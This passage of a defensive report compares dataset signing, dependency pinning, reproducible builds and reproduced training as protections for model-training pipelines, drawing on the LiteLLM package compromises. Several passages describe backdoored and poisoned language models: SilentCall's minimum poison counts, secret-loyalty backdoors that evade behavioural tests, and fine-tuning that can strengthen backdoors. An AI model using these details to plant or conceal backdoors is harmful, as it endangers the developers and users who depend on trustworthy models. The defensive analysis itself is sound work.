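Anyone trying to rebuild the packages in March would have failed at the first step, because GitHub had no tag for either malicious version. The missing tags were a reason not to install those versions, but they wouldn't have proved an attack, since projects sometimes publish a package before adding the tag. ITPro reported that the security company Endor Labs found the proof by comparing the packages with the public repository, which didn't contain the malicious code.

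LiteLLM made the same kind of comparison when it checked its older releases. It downloaded each published file, computed its SHA-256 digest, searched it for known signs of the malware and compared the contents with the corresponding Git commit. All 20 PyPI releases and all 20 container images matched. LiteLLM did this after the attack and did not require a bit-for-bit rebuild, but the exercise shows that the check was practical for this project.

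In October, version 1.107.0 had a public tag, which IT-Administrator says was clean. According to TecnoAndroid, the attacker left the application's code unchanged and added three files to the installation package. A package rebuilt from the official tag wouldn't have contained those files. An investigator would still have had to decide whether they were harmless products of the release process, but files that make code run whenever Python starts deserve immediate attention.

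Rebuilding from the wrong source could have failed to expose the attack, as it could have with xz. If the rebuilder had used Berri-AI/litellm, the repository named in the container's build record, the rebuild would probably have included the malware and matched the published image. The rebuilder had to start from the genuine repository's address and check the address in the build record against it.

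An exact match between the rebuilt and published packages may not have been possible. The October release came as seven builds for macOS, Linux and Windows, which suggests that LiteLLM contained compiled code, and rebuilding tools handle compiled code badly. But a team could have found this malware without an exact match by comparing the lists of files in the two packages and inspecting any extra files.

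Such a check protects a team only if it finishes before the team installs the package. A team that installed the new version and started the comparison at the same time would have discovered the malware only after it had run.

### Data verified before the malware arrived

Dataset signing would not have kept either attacker out. Both delivered malware through a Python package, and a signed manifest of 2 million documents doesn't cover Python packages. The signature would still have verified after the attack if nobody had changed the documents.

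The malware could still have invalidated an earlier check. Suppose the example team verified its documents on Monday, installed LiteLLM 1.107.0 on the training cluster on Wednesday and started training on Friday. One of the added files started a program that looked for new code every hour and ran whatever it downloaded. The attacker could have used it to edit the documents on Thursday if the infected account had write access to them.

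A second check on Friday would have found those edits only if the checking program was trustworthy. If the team had written it in Python and run it in the infected environment, the malware would have started before the check, and further code from the attacker could then have made the check report a match. If the team also kept its private signing key on the cluster, the attacker could have stolen it and signed a new manifest for the altered documents.

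The malware could also have changed documents in memory after they passed a check, without editing the stored copies. It could have altered the loss calculation or the order of the batches too. The team would have to repeat part of the run on a clean machine to find such changes.

Pinning the training container might not have kept the malware off the training machines either. Endor Labs found that the March malware tried to spread through Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster, by placing a container with special privileges on every machine. If another team had installed LiteLLM elsewhere on the same cluster, the malware could have reached machines where every package was pinned.

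After an infection, the example team should therefore check its data from a machine that never had the malicious package, using a manifest and public key stored elsewhere. Even using pip to look for the October malware was risky, because starting Python ran the malware again. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM advised deleting the malicious files without using Python and preferably rebuilding the whole environment.

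The public accounts describe theft but no altered models. Microsoft's *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) identifies credential theft and the loading of remote code. The Vanguard USA reported that within about four and a half hours, the October attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Wiz linked this to a known type of fraud in which criminals run AI services at the victim's expense. But the October malware could download new instructions every hour, so analysing the package can't establish everything that ran on a particular machine.

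## Which compromises does each defence catch, and do the layers add up?

Dataset signing, dependency pinning and reproducible builds mostly catch different compromises, so using all three catches more kinds of compromise but adds little redundancy against any one of them. Of the eleven compromises in the table below, seven are caught by only one of the three defences and three are caught by two. No defence in the table catches poison that was already in the data when the publisher collected it. Even where several checks apply to the same attack, they add much less protection if one stolen credential can disable them all.

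### Eleven compromises and four checks

The last column covers reproduced training, in which a second party repeats all or part of the run and compares the weights. The table assumes the example team uses every defence well. It checks its data against a signed manifest just before training, on a machine the attacker doesn't control. It installs packages only from a full lockfile and records hashes for its container, compiler, driver and base model. Somebody else rebuilds each package from the public source code, and the team waits for the result before installing it.

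| Compromise | Dataset signing | Pinning | Reproducible software builds | Reproduced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison present at collection | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Data changed after signing | Catches | Misses | Misses | Catches if the second trainer has an unaltered copy |
| Expired-domain substitution | Catches if the publisher hashed the files before the domain changed hands | Misses | Misses | Catches if the second trainer downloaded the files before then |
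| Malicious new package version | Misses | Catches if the team stays on an earlier version | Catches if the public source is clean | Catches if the weights change and the second trainer built the package from clean source |
| Malicious code already in the pinned version | Misses | Misses | Catches if the public source is clean | Catches if the weights change and the second trainer built the package from clean source |
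| Tampered release pipeline | Misses | Catches if the team stays on an earlier version | Catches if the rebuilder uses the genuine source and another pipeline | Catches if the weights change and the second trainer built the package from clean source |
| Malicious source commit | Misses | Catches if the team stays on an earlier version | Misses | Misses |
| Insider change to training code | Misses | Misses | Catches if the change is in the container but not in the source | Catches if the second trainer uses the code from before the change |
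| Altered base model | Misses | Catches if the team recorded the hash before the change | Misses | Catches if the second trainer has an unaltered copy |
| Compromised compiler or driver | Misses | Catches if the team stays on an earlier version | Catches if the rebuilder has the source and a clean compiler | Catches if the weights change and the second trainer's tools are clean |
| Tampering during the run | Catches if it alters documents before a check on the GPU | Misses | Misses | Catches if the checker reruns the affected part |

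Only one of the 44 cells is an unconditional catch, and 22 are misses. The other 21 depend on a condition, usually that somebody still has a clean file, clean source code or a clean machine to compare with.

### Why so many cells are conditional

Pinning can help in five rows, in each case because the team recorded its file before the attack. If the team updates to the malicious version, the row for malicious code already in the pinned version applies instead, and pinning does nothing. The software rows broadly agree with *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, Ponta and colleagues, 2023), which matches 33 safeguards to the attacks they address. It lists version pinning as having at least some effect on every attack that corrupts a legitimate package, but reproducible builds as having an effect only on attacks during building or distribution, not on malicious changes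 to the source.

Their count of real attacks also shows a gap in the table. By February 2023 they had collected 26 attacks that used lookalike names, compared with 25 through distribution sites, 20 through source repositories and 14 through build systems. None of the three defences checks the name when a developer adds a package, so that check is a separate task. If the developer mistypes the name, the lockfile pins the wrong package and keeps installing it. A rebuild doesn't help either if the attacker has published matching source code.

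Reproduced training can catch something in nine of the table's eleven rows, but it detects only changes to the weights, so it would have missed the password theft in both LiteLLM attacks. In several rows, repeating the run is also unnecessary if the second trainer has an unaltered copy of the data or the base model, because the two parties can compare hashes in minutes.

Compromised compilers are hard to catch by having a second trainer repeat the training. The second trainer can avoid a suspect compiler by using a different one, but that compiler may order the arithmetic differently, and then the results won't match even if neither compiler is compromised. Some compiler attacks, such as the one in *ImpNet*, act after training, when the model is compiled for deployment. Repeating the training would miss them unless the second trainer also repeated that compilation.

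Whether pinning catches an insider's change to the training code is contested. The team records a digest of its container, which would expose someone who altered the finished container. But the team builds a new container whenever it changes its own code, so an insider who edits the repository gets a new digest in the ordinary way. The same edit will also appear in every honest rebuild, so comparing rebuilds won't reveal it.

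The base-model row marks dataset signing as a miss because the signature covers only the documents. If the model's publisher signs the model, the team can also detect changes made after that signing and before the team recorded its own hash. Neither the publisher's signature nor the team's hash would reveal a backdoor introduced during the publisher's own training.

If tampering happens during the run, a check on the GPU can detect an altered document but not altered weights. Rerunning only a small sample of the run will probably miss a single altered segment.

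### Where two checks act in turn

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats depth as covering the same risk in several ways. By that definition, the three defences have depth against three compromises: malicious new package versions, tampered release pipelines and compromised compilers. For the first two, the pin protects the team until it updates, and the rebuild then checks the new version. The two checks work at different times and on different evidence, so one can succeed where the other fails.

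Even this depth is uneven, because existing rebuilding tools handle compiled packages badly. For much GPU software the team has only the pin, and it can't rebuild a closed driver at all. The three defences provide no depth for the data rows, because neither a lockfile nor a rebuilt package shows whether somebody edited a document.

The failure of one defence can also weaken another. Malware that arrives in a package can edit the documents and then tamper with the program that checks them. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call a failure that spreads from one part of a system to others a cross-layer cascade. If pinning and the signature check run on the same machine, a failure of pinning makes a failure of the signature check more likely, so counting them as two layers would overstate the protection.

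### What one shared credential does to the arithmetic

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the usual numerical argument for layers. A single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a 1% risk. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten leave a risk of one in ten billion, as long as they fail independently and an accident requires all ten to fail. But if an event that happens one time in a hundred can disable all ten, the risk is back to about 1%, no better than with the single safeguard.

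A formula for this comes from *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on safety at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. It separates the chance that a common cause defeats two barriers from the chance that they fail for unrelated reasons. For three checks of equal quality, the same reasoning gives

P = c + (1 − c)m³.

P is the share of attacks that get past all three checks, c is the share in which a common cause disables all the checks, and m is the share of the remaining attacks that each check misses.

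Suppose a malicious package alters a model's weights. This is one of the few attacks that pinning, an independent rebuild and reproduced training could each catch. Suppose also that each check misses 20% of such attacks, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the checks are independent, c is zero and the three together miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Now suppose that in one attack in ten, the attacker seizes a credential that disables all three. The combined miss rate becomes

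0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072, or about 10.7%.

That's 13 times as many successful attacks, and the stolen credential accounts for 93% of them. Improving the checks hardly helps. Halving each check's miss rate to 10% lowers the total only to 10.1%. Adding two more checks of the original quality lowers it to 10.0% if the same credential disables those as well. Halving the chance that an attacker gets the credential lowers the total to 5.8%.

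The 0.8% figure also applies only to attacks that have to pass all three checks. A document edited after signing might be subject only to the signature check.

### What makes the checks independent

LiteLLM's October attack is a real example of a common cause. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), LiteLLM's experimental platform proposed code changes using an unrestricted personal GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. Whoever held the token could defeat both the branch protection and the approval rule. This later investigation makes it hard to defend the word "independent" in LiteLLM's (2026) statement, written on the day of the attack, that the attacker "had to compromise multiple independent security controls". An account for that platform alone, with permission only to propose changes, would have given the attacker much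 less access.

The rule that tied approval to one laptop was different, because a stolen GitHub token couldn't satisfy it. LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week, although an attacker with the owner's access might have been able to remove it anyway. LiteLLM said customers who used the private enterprise release were unaffected. That is consistent with the purpose of a separate release channel, but we can't tell from one attack how much the separation helped.

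*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* explains that two protective systems are less likely to fail together if they measure different things or use different technologies, signal paths or power supplies. For the example team, the closest equivalents are separate keys, administrators, build systems and verifiers.

The team should keep its data-signing key away from the release pipeline and the training cluster, so that a thief who steals the software-publishing credential can't also sign a new data manifest. When the team replaces its keys, it should revoke all the old ones at once. The maker of the Trivy scanner failed to do this before the March attack.

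Separate administrators matter because someone with enough access can turn off a check or replace the public key it uses. The team can look for this weakness by listing which checks each administrator account could disable. If one account can disable them all, the chance that someone steals or misuses it is part of c in the formula.

A rebuild provides independent evidence only if the rebuilder uses a separate build system, ideally one with a different cloud provider and staff. Otherwise an intruder can alter both builds in the same way. The program that compares the results should also run on a machine that neither builder controls, or the intruder could make it report a match.

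Independence is hardest to arrange for human or AI reviewers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write, defend and test software, describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had several programs written separately to one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs, written in three languages by five coding agents using 23 models, and also found substantial shared failure.

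The paper cites further evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models get more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models similar to itself. So if one AI model writes the team's training code and another reviews it, the team can't multiply the two models' miss rates to estimate how often both will miss an error. Checking the loss calculation by hand, or testing its output against a known answer, would add a different kind of evidence.

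Adding a security tool can create a common point of failure. LiteLLM used Trivy to look for weaknesses in its software, but in March Trivy gave the attackers a way in. ITPro quoted a researcher at Endor Labs who thinks the group deliberately chose security tools because such tools run where there are likely to be valuable credentials. Each scanner is another dependency, so the team should pin it and give it access only to the files it scans.

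### Measures for what the three defences miss

The row for poison present at collection is the only one in which every check misses, but other compromises also get past every check when the conditions in their rows aren't met. Pinning no longer helps once the team updates to a version with a malicious source commit. An insider's change to the repository also passes if the second trainer uses the same code, and so does a base model that its publisher has already backdoored. Comparing files or weights also cannot stop malware from stealing passwords or keys.

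Filtering is the most direct measure against poisoned data. In the simulated comment attack described earlier, ordinary language and quality filters removed 94.5% of the planted comments that had survived the conversion to plain text. About one in 18 still got through, so an attacker could compensate by posting about 18 times as many. Those filters weren't designed to detect poison, so a specialised filter might do better, though it would have difficulty detecting poison written as ordinary prose.

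The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests training several models on different datasets, or on parts of one dataset, and comparing their results. Suppose an attacker has scattered 1,000 poisoned documents at random through a team's 2 million. If the team splits the data into five equal parts and fine-tunes a model on each, each part will contain about 200 poisoned documents. In the *SilentCall* experiments, no model learned a backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, so if the same threshold applied here, none of the five models would be backdoored. An attacker who planted 5,000 documents could still compromise all five, and other backdoors need fewer examples. Total training time would be about the same, but each model would learn from less data, and running all five afterwards would take about five times as much compute as running one.

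Code review addresses malicious source commits and changes by insiders. Ladisa and colleagues report how 17 specialists rated the usefulness of each safeguard relative to its cost. Protecting the main branch, which prevents unapproved changes to the main code, scored highest, at 2.10. Reviewing proposed changes scored 1.21, and reading source code by hand scored 0.85. These are opinions, not measured detection rates, but the low score for manual reading makes sense for a team with 180 packages. Reading the team's own training code is a much smaller job, and the reader has a reasonable chance of noticing an altered loss calculation.

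Review fails if the reviewer is the attacker, as happened with xz, where the attacker had become a maintainer. *Development-time threats*, from the software-security non-profit OWASP, recommends that different people write, review and deploy the settings that shape a model's behaviour, including the reward functions used in reinforcement learning. The same rule would also suit the code that calculates the loss or chooses the order of the documents. It forces a dishonest insider to find an accomplice or steal another login, which is harder than acting alone but still possible, as October's attack showed.

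Isolating the training machines limits what malware can do after it has passed the other checks. OWASP advises keeping the training environment separate from ordinary development and giving access only to people who need it. It warns that malicious development tools may otherwise reach the data or the weights. For the example team, this means keeping cloud passwords and signing keys off the cluster and blocking internet connections during training. The October malware fetched new code every hour. Without a connection, it could not have received that code or sent stolen keys directly to the attacker. Malware that already contained code for altering the weights would still work.

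The evidence for isolation comes from incidents, not experiments. The Hugging Face intruder moved from one data-processing worker into several clusters. Dholakia and Jaff's list of causes for the March attack on LiteLLM starts with the environment that every step of its pipeline shared. These cases are a good argument for separating machines, but they don't measure how often separation stops an attacker.

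The team can use a trusted execution environment to protect against tampering during the run, if it trusts the processor's maker. Spoczynski and colleagues designed Atlas to defend against an attacker who wants a trusted service to put a legitimate signature on a tampered model, much as LiteLLM's pipeline signed tampered software in October. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends accepting only signed versions of the underlying drivers and firmware, and using verified boot, which checks the software as a machine starts. These measures keep out unsigned replacements but not a malicious driver that the manufacturer has signed.

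Behavioural tests are the last chance to find a backdoor before the team deploys the model, but they rarely detected the hidden allegiance in the secret-loyalty experiments. Monitoring an agent in use worked much better in the *SilentCall* tests, so monitoring is a better second line of defence for the example team than a long list of test questions, provided that the harm would be an action the monitor can recognise.

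The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use, because removing or altering weights can disrupt what an attacker has hidden in them. But fine-tuning a suspect model doesn't necessarily make it safer. Clean training weakened the backdoor in the language-switching experiment but strengthened the backdoor in the command-running experiments.

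A finished model also needs protection between training and deployment. OWASP recommends recording a checksum of the approved weights and checking the weights against it before each deployment and update. This takes little effort and catches weights replaced after approval, but not a backdoor introduced during training.

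## Which defences should an organisation put in place first?

Almost any organisation that trains models should start with a full lockfile and a wait of about a week before it accepts new package versions. Both take little work, and the wait alone would have kept out most of the malicious releases in the best available sample of attacks. A protected copy of the training data usually comes next, and independent rebuilds come last. Developers of the most capable models should rebuild their software earlier, because their likely attackers can outlast a waiting period. This exception is a judgement, since nobody has publicly documented such an attacker tampering with a training run.

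### The evidence for starting with packages

Santos-Grueiro (*A Difference Without a Distinction*, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks in which someone used a maintainer's stolen login or upload token to publish malicious versions of existing packages. Ten were on npm and two on PyPI, including the March attack on LiteLLM. Half of the 41 malicious releases were gone within about three hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The five that lasted longer than a day came from two attacks, so a one-day cooldown would have fully stopped the other ten.

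The study also tested a check in pnpm, another package manager for JavaScript. The check can refuse a release that has weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package, for example because an attestation is missing. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence of their own. It also works only for packages whose earlier releases had such evidence, which was true of 17.5% of the 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised since April 2023. An organisation that has time for only one of these measures should choose the cooldown.

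This evidence favours defences against quick, noisy thieves, because those are the attackers people catch. The sample wouldn't include a package that had altered models for a year without anyone noticing.

### Three organisations and three orders

The costs in this table are rough estimates, not measurements.

| | Small team that fine-tunes open models | Company that trains on its own records | Developer of frontier models |
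|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Password thieves | Password thieves, insiders, contractors | The same, plus states and patient infiltrators |
| First | Full lockfile and seven-day cooldown | Full lockfile and seven-day cooldown | Private mirror of approved, pinned packages |
| Second | Hashed copy of the data | Signed data, including labels | Two independent builds of the training software |
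| Third | Two builds of its own container | Two builds of its own container | Data signed at every stage, then sampled reruns of training |
| Set-up cost | Days | Weeks | Months, with dedicated staff |
| Running cost | About half a day a month | The same, plus signing each day's corrections | Full-time staff and about 5% more computing |
| Delay | About three weeks for ordinary updates | The same, plus up to a day for corrected data | A week or more for packages, plus a rebuild before each run |

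### A small team that fine-tunes open models

The example team has little that a determined attacker would want, but password thieves like those behind the LiteLLM attacks can harm it without targeting it.

Reviewing every update to 180 packages would take this team about seven hours a week, which is probably too much. It can instead update once a month, rely mainly on the cooldown, and read only the list of new packages and new maintainers. An ordinary fix then arrives about 22 days late on average. The team should make exceptions for urgent flaws in the programs that read its web documents.

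A plain list of hashes protects the data nearly as well as a signature if the same few people collect the documents and train on them. Keeping the list on a machine that the cluster can't write to matters more than signing it. Checking all 2 terabytes against the list takes two hours at most. Rebuilding other people's packages isn't worth the team's time, because explaining the mismatches could take 41 to 82 hours. The team can instead use the results that OSS Rebuild publishes.

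The team also has to choose carefully which copy of a model it uses. Many people download a quantised copy, which stores the weights in fewer bits so that the model runs on a smaller machine. The original publisher's signature doesn't cover that copy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded the full build environment, so an outsider couldn't reproduce any of the files from the published details alone.

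However, in a trial on four of the repositories, the researchers reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit after supplying a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each part of the model. A small team can avoid the problem by downloading the original weights, checking them and quantising them itself.

### A company that trains on its own records

Suppose a health insurer trains a model to set premiums, using 5 million claims that total 20 gigabytes. Outside contractors labelled some of the claims. An employee, a contractor or an intruder might edit this data, and claimants write some of the text themselves, but nobody can poison it by buying an expired domain.

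The insurer should still pin its packages first, because it faces the same thieves as everybody else and a lockfile takes little time to set up. But it should sign its data instead of just keeping a list of hashes, because several departments handle the records. The department that owns the claims should sign each export, including the labels, with a key that the training team can't use. A complete check takes about a minute at the slowest hashing rate quoted earlier, so the insurer can do one before every training run.

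Signing corrections takes more work. Under official guidance, whoever changes the data should sign the change, so the insurer would have to manage a signing identity for every person who corrects claims. It could instead combine each day's corrections into one signed version, which is simpler, but it would then need a separate log to record who changed what.

The evidence for putting data second is limited to one well-known insider case, the ByteDance intern, and laboratory work such as Dahme's experiment with changed labels. A better argument than the number of known attacks is that checking takes little effort. The insurer should also measure accuracy for each class of claim, to catch labels that were wrong before signing.

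### A developer of frontier models

A frontier developer has to plan for attackers who will spend years on a single target. A seven-day cooldown won't stop someone as patient as the xz attacker, who can keep malware dormant for longer than that.

The developer should build its training container and its own GPU programs on each of two separately run systems before it invests heavily in signing data. Someone who alters the container can change how the whole model trains and disable the signature check, whereas editing a stored file changes only a few documents. Software that the developer builds itself is also easier to rebuild.

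Signing comes third partly because it doesn't stop data that was already poisoned on the open web, where much of a frontier model's data comes from. Signatures are still useful inside the company, where the data passes through many teams and programs.

Repeating parts of the training run comes last because it costs the most. Repeating 5% of a $100 million run would cost about $5 million. A company of this size can afford that, but the repeat will catch less if the company hasn't already secured the software that both runs use. The company should also sign every model it publishes, as NVIDIA does in its catalogue, because thousands of smaller teams may build on it.

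### What official guidance asks for

The three government documents most relevant to these choices only make recommendations. *AI Data Security* (2025) covers data in the most detail. The US National Security Agency wrote it with the US agencies CISA and the FBI and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends signing the original data and every revision, preferably with quantum-resistant signatures. It also recommends that publishers attach a hash to each item and that users discard any item that doesn't match its hash. If the signed database fails its certificate check at the start of a training run, the document recommends that the team abort the run and audit the data.

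The NSA guidance covers only data and refers readers to NIST's general security controls for the rest. It doesn't mention dependency pinning or reproducible builds, so an organisation that followed it alone would have been exposed to both LiteLLM attacks.

Its advice on web data is also stricter than many small teams will accept. If an organisation lacks the resources to check web-crawled data for malicious material, the agencies recommend not using it until there are better ways to establish trust. That would rule out the example team's 2 million documents. The agencies have a point, because none of the three defences catches poison that was already in the data when it was collected. A workable compromise is to train mainly on documents from known publishers and moderated sites.

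The agencies also suggest asking dataset and model providers for a formal certificate that their data contains no known compromised material. A provider can honestly sign one without ever having looked for poisoned data, so the certificate gives less assurance than it seems to.

The Australian Signals Directorate's October 2025 guidance on AI supply chains, written for government and large organisations, recommends checksums and signatures for data, models and software, but doesn't name pinning. It also recommends reproducible builds of models, in which a developer releases a model's components with build instructions, and users assemble the model and compare checksums. Rebuilding a large language model this way could mean repeating its training, which few users could afford. Rebuilding a quantised copy or a small fine-tuned addition to a model is more realistic.

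NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) adapts the agency's general framework for secure software development, SP 800-218, to generative AI. It recommends checking the integrity and origin of models and datasets before using them, looking for signs of poisoning in training data, and giving users hashes or signatures for released models. A hash-locked install is one way to do the same kind of integrity check on software. SP 800-218 lists reproducible builds as an example of good practice.

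### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is binding, but it doesn't prescribe any of the three defences. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make those systems suitably secure. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate the training data or the pre-trained components used in training. The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, can choose the methods.

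The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and health insurance, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The insurer in the example therefore has until December 2027 to comply. The small team has no duty under Article 15 unless it provides a high-risk system.

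Article 55 separately requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. This duty has applied to newly released models since August 2, 2025.

### Publishing signatures and checking them

The share of Python software with attestations depends on how you count it. PyPI (2025) reported that 17% of the year's uploads had one. Solarin and colleagues found attestations on the latest version of 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across the four registries they studied. In Santos-Grueiro's samples of projects that publish regularly, 40% of PyPI packages had an attestation on at least one release. These results are compatible because active projects upload more files and probably adopt new tools sooner.

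Signatures on models were very rare in the last broad count. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that about 1,240 of the 2.02 million changes uploaded to Hugging Face repositories in 2023 were signed, or 0.1%. Hugging Face marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. The count predates newer tools for signing models, and there seems to be no comparable count for datasets.

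In the sample by He and colleagues, 44% of npm projects on GitHub used lockfiles. This is the nearest available figure, but it is weak evidence of how many AI teams use hash-locked dependencies, because npm's lockfiles normally include hashes and some Python lists of pinned packages don't.

These figures don't measure how many users check a signature before installing or training, because they only count what people publish or record. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned on pnpm's check. That is tiny for a registry as large as npm, although private projects may use the check too.

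The study also helps explain why so few people check. With the setting on, pnpm blocked the latest version of 1.6% of the most popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. One genuine security fix, version 6.3.1 of the semver package, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. A maintainer had published it by hand, so it lacked the attestation that earlier releases had.

Users respond to such failures by making exceptions. Of the repositories with the check turned on, 37.1% exempted at least one release, and 290 exempted whole packages. Exempting a whole package would let a malicious version of it through, so it's safer to exempt only the exact version that someone has reviewed.

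The number of false alarms also depends on which parts of a signer's identity are compared. When Santos-Grueiro compared the full identity between releases, 75.8% of packages with at least two signed releases set off an alert, mostly because the identity included the name of a Git branch or tag. Ignoring that name reduced the share to 13.9%.

### Who should carry the cost

The NSA guidance makes the organisation that uses training data ultimately responsible for keeping malicious material out of it. For software, by contrast, He et al. argue that protecting important packages for everyone, including by coordinated pinning, works better than leaving each project to protect itself.

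Requiring signatures seems to get most files signed, and automating the process seems to help keep those signatures valid. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023, compared with 1.0% on Docker Hub, where signing was optional. But only 72.9% of Maven Central's signatures were valid, and almost all the failures involved missing, expired or otherwise faulty keys. The researchers found no invalid signatures on Docker Hub, where the signing tool handled most of the process automatically.

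PyPI does not require attestations, but its standard workflow generates them automatically by default. Once a small project has set up that workflow, attestations take almost no work because, as Sigstore explains, the project has no keys to manage.

Registries can also make rebuilding easier. Rust packages on Crates.io usually record the exact source commit inside the package. Among packages without attestations, Solarin and colleagues could rebuild and match about 65% on Crates.io and about 32% on PyPI. Some of the difference is because Rust packages contain source code instead of compiled programs, but the recorded commit also removes a common cause of failure.

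The main objection to relying on registries is that they have very few staff. PyPI served 2.56 trillion requests in 2025, yet its safety team has one person (Hopper, 2026, *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*). Hopper describes a phishing attack in July 2025 that tricked four maintainers into logging in to a fake PyPI site. The attacker used their access to publish two malicious versions of the num2words package.

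Automatic signing can also favour projects that use particular companies' services. When PyPI announced attestations in 2024, one user asked how projects outside GitHub could take part. PyPI has since extended attestations to every service that supports Trusted Publishing, including some self-hosted GitLab servers.

Registries and hubs should do the checks whose results are the same for everyone, such as whether a package matches its public source. If 1,000 small teams each spent 41 hours explaining the same mismatches, they would spend 41,000 hours on work that one well-funded service could do for all of them. Companies that depend on a registry have good reason to pay for that service. Each organisation still has to decide which versions to install and which publishers to trust, and only the insurer can sign its own claims.

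Santos-Grueiro proposes that registries let each project declare which release pipelines may publish its packages, and reject uploads from anywhere else. In the reconstructed attacks, this would have blocked the same 17 malicious releases as pnpm's check, without requiring any action from users. It wouldn't have stopped the October LiteLLM attack, which used the project's own pipeline. Maintainers would also have to send every urgent fix through the declared pipeline, which seems reasonable. When the maintainers of the npm package uuid published a security fix by hand on April 29, 2026, pnpm's check blocked it, and they released it again through their usual pipeline five days later.
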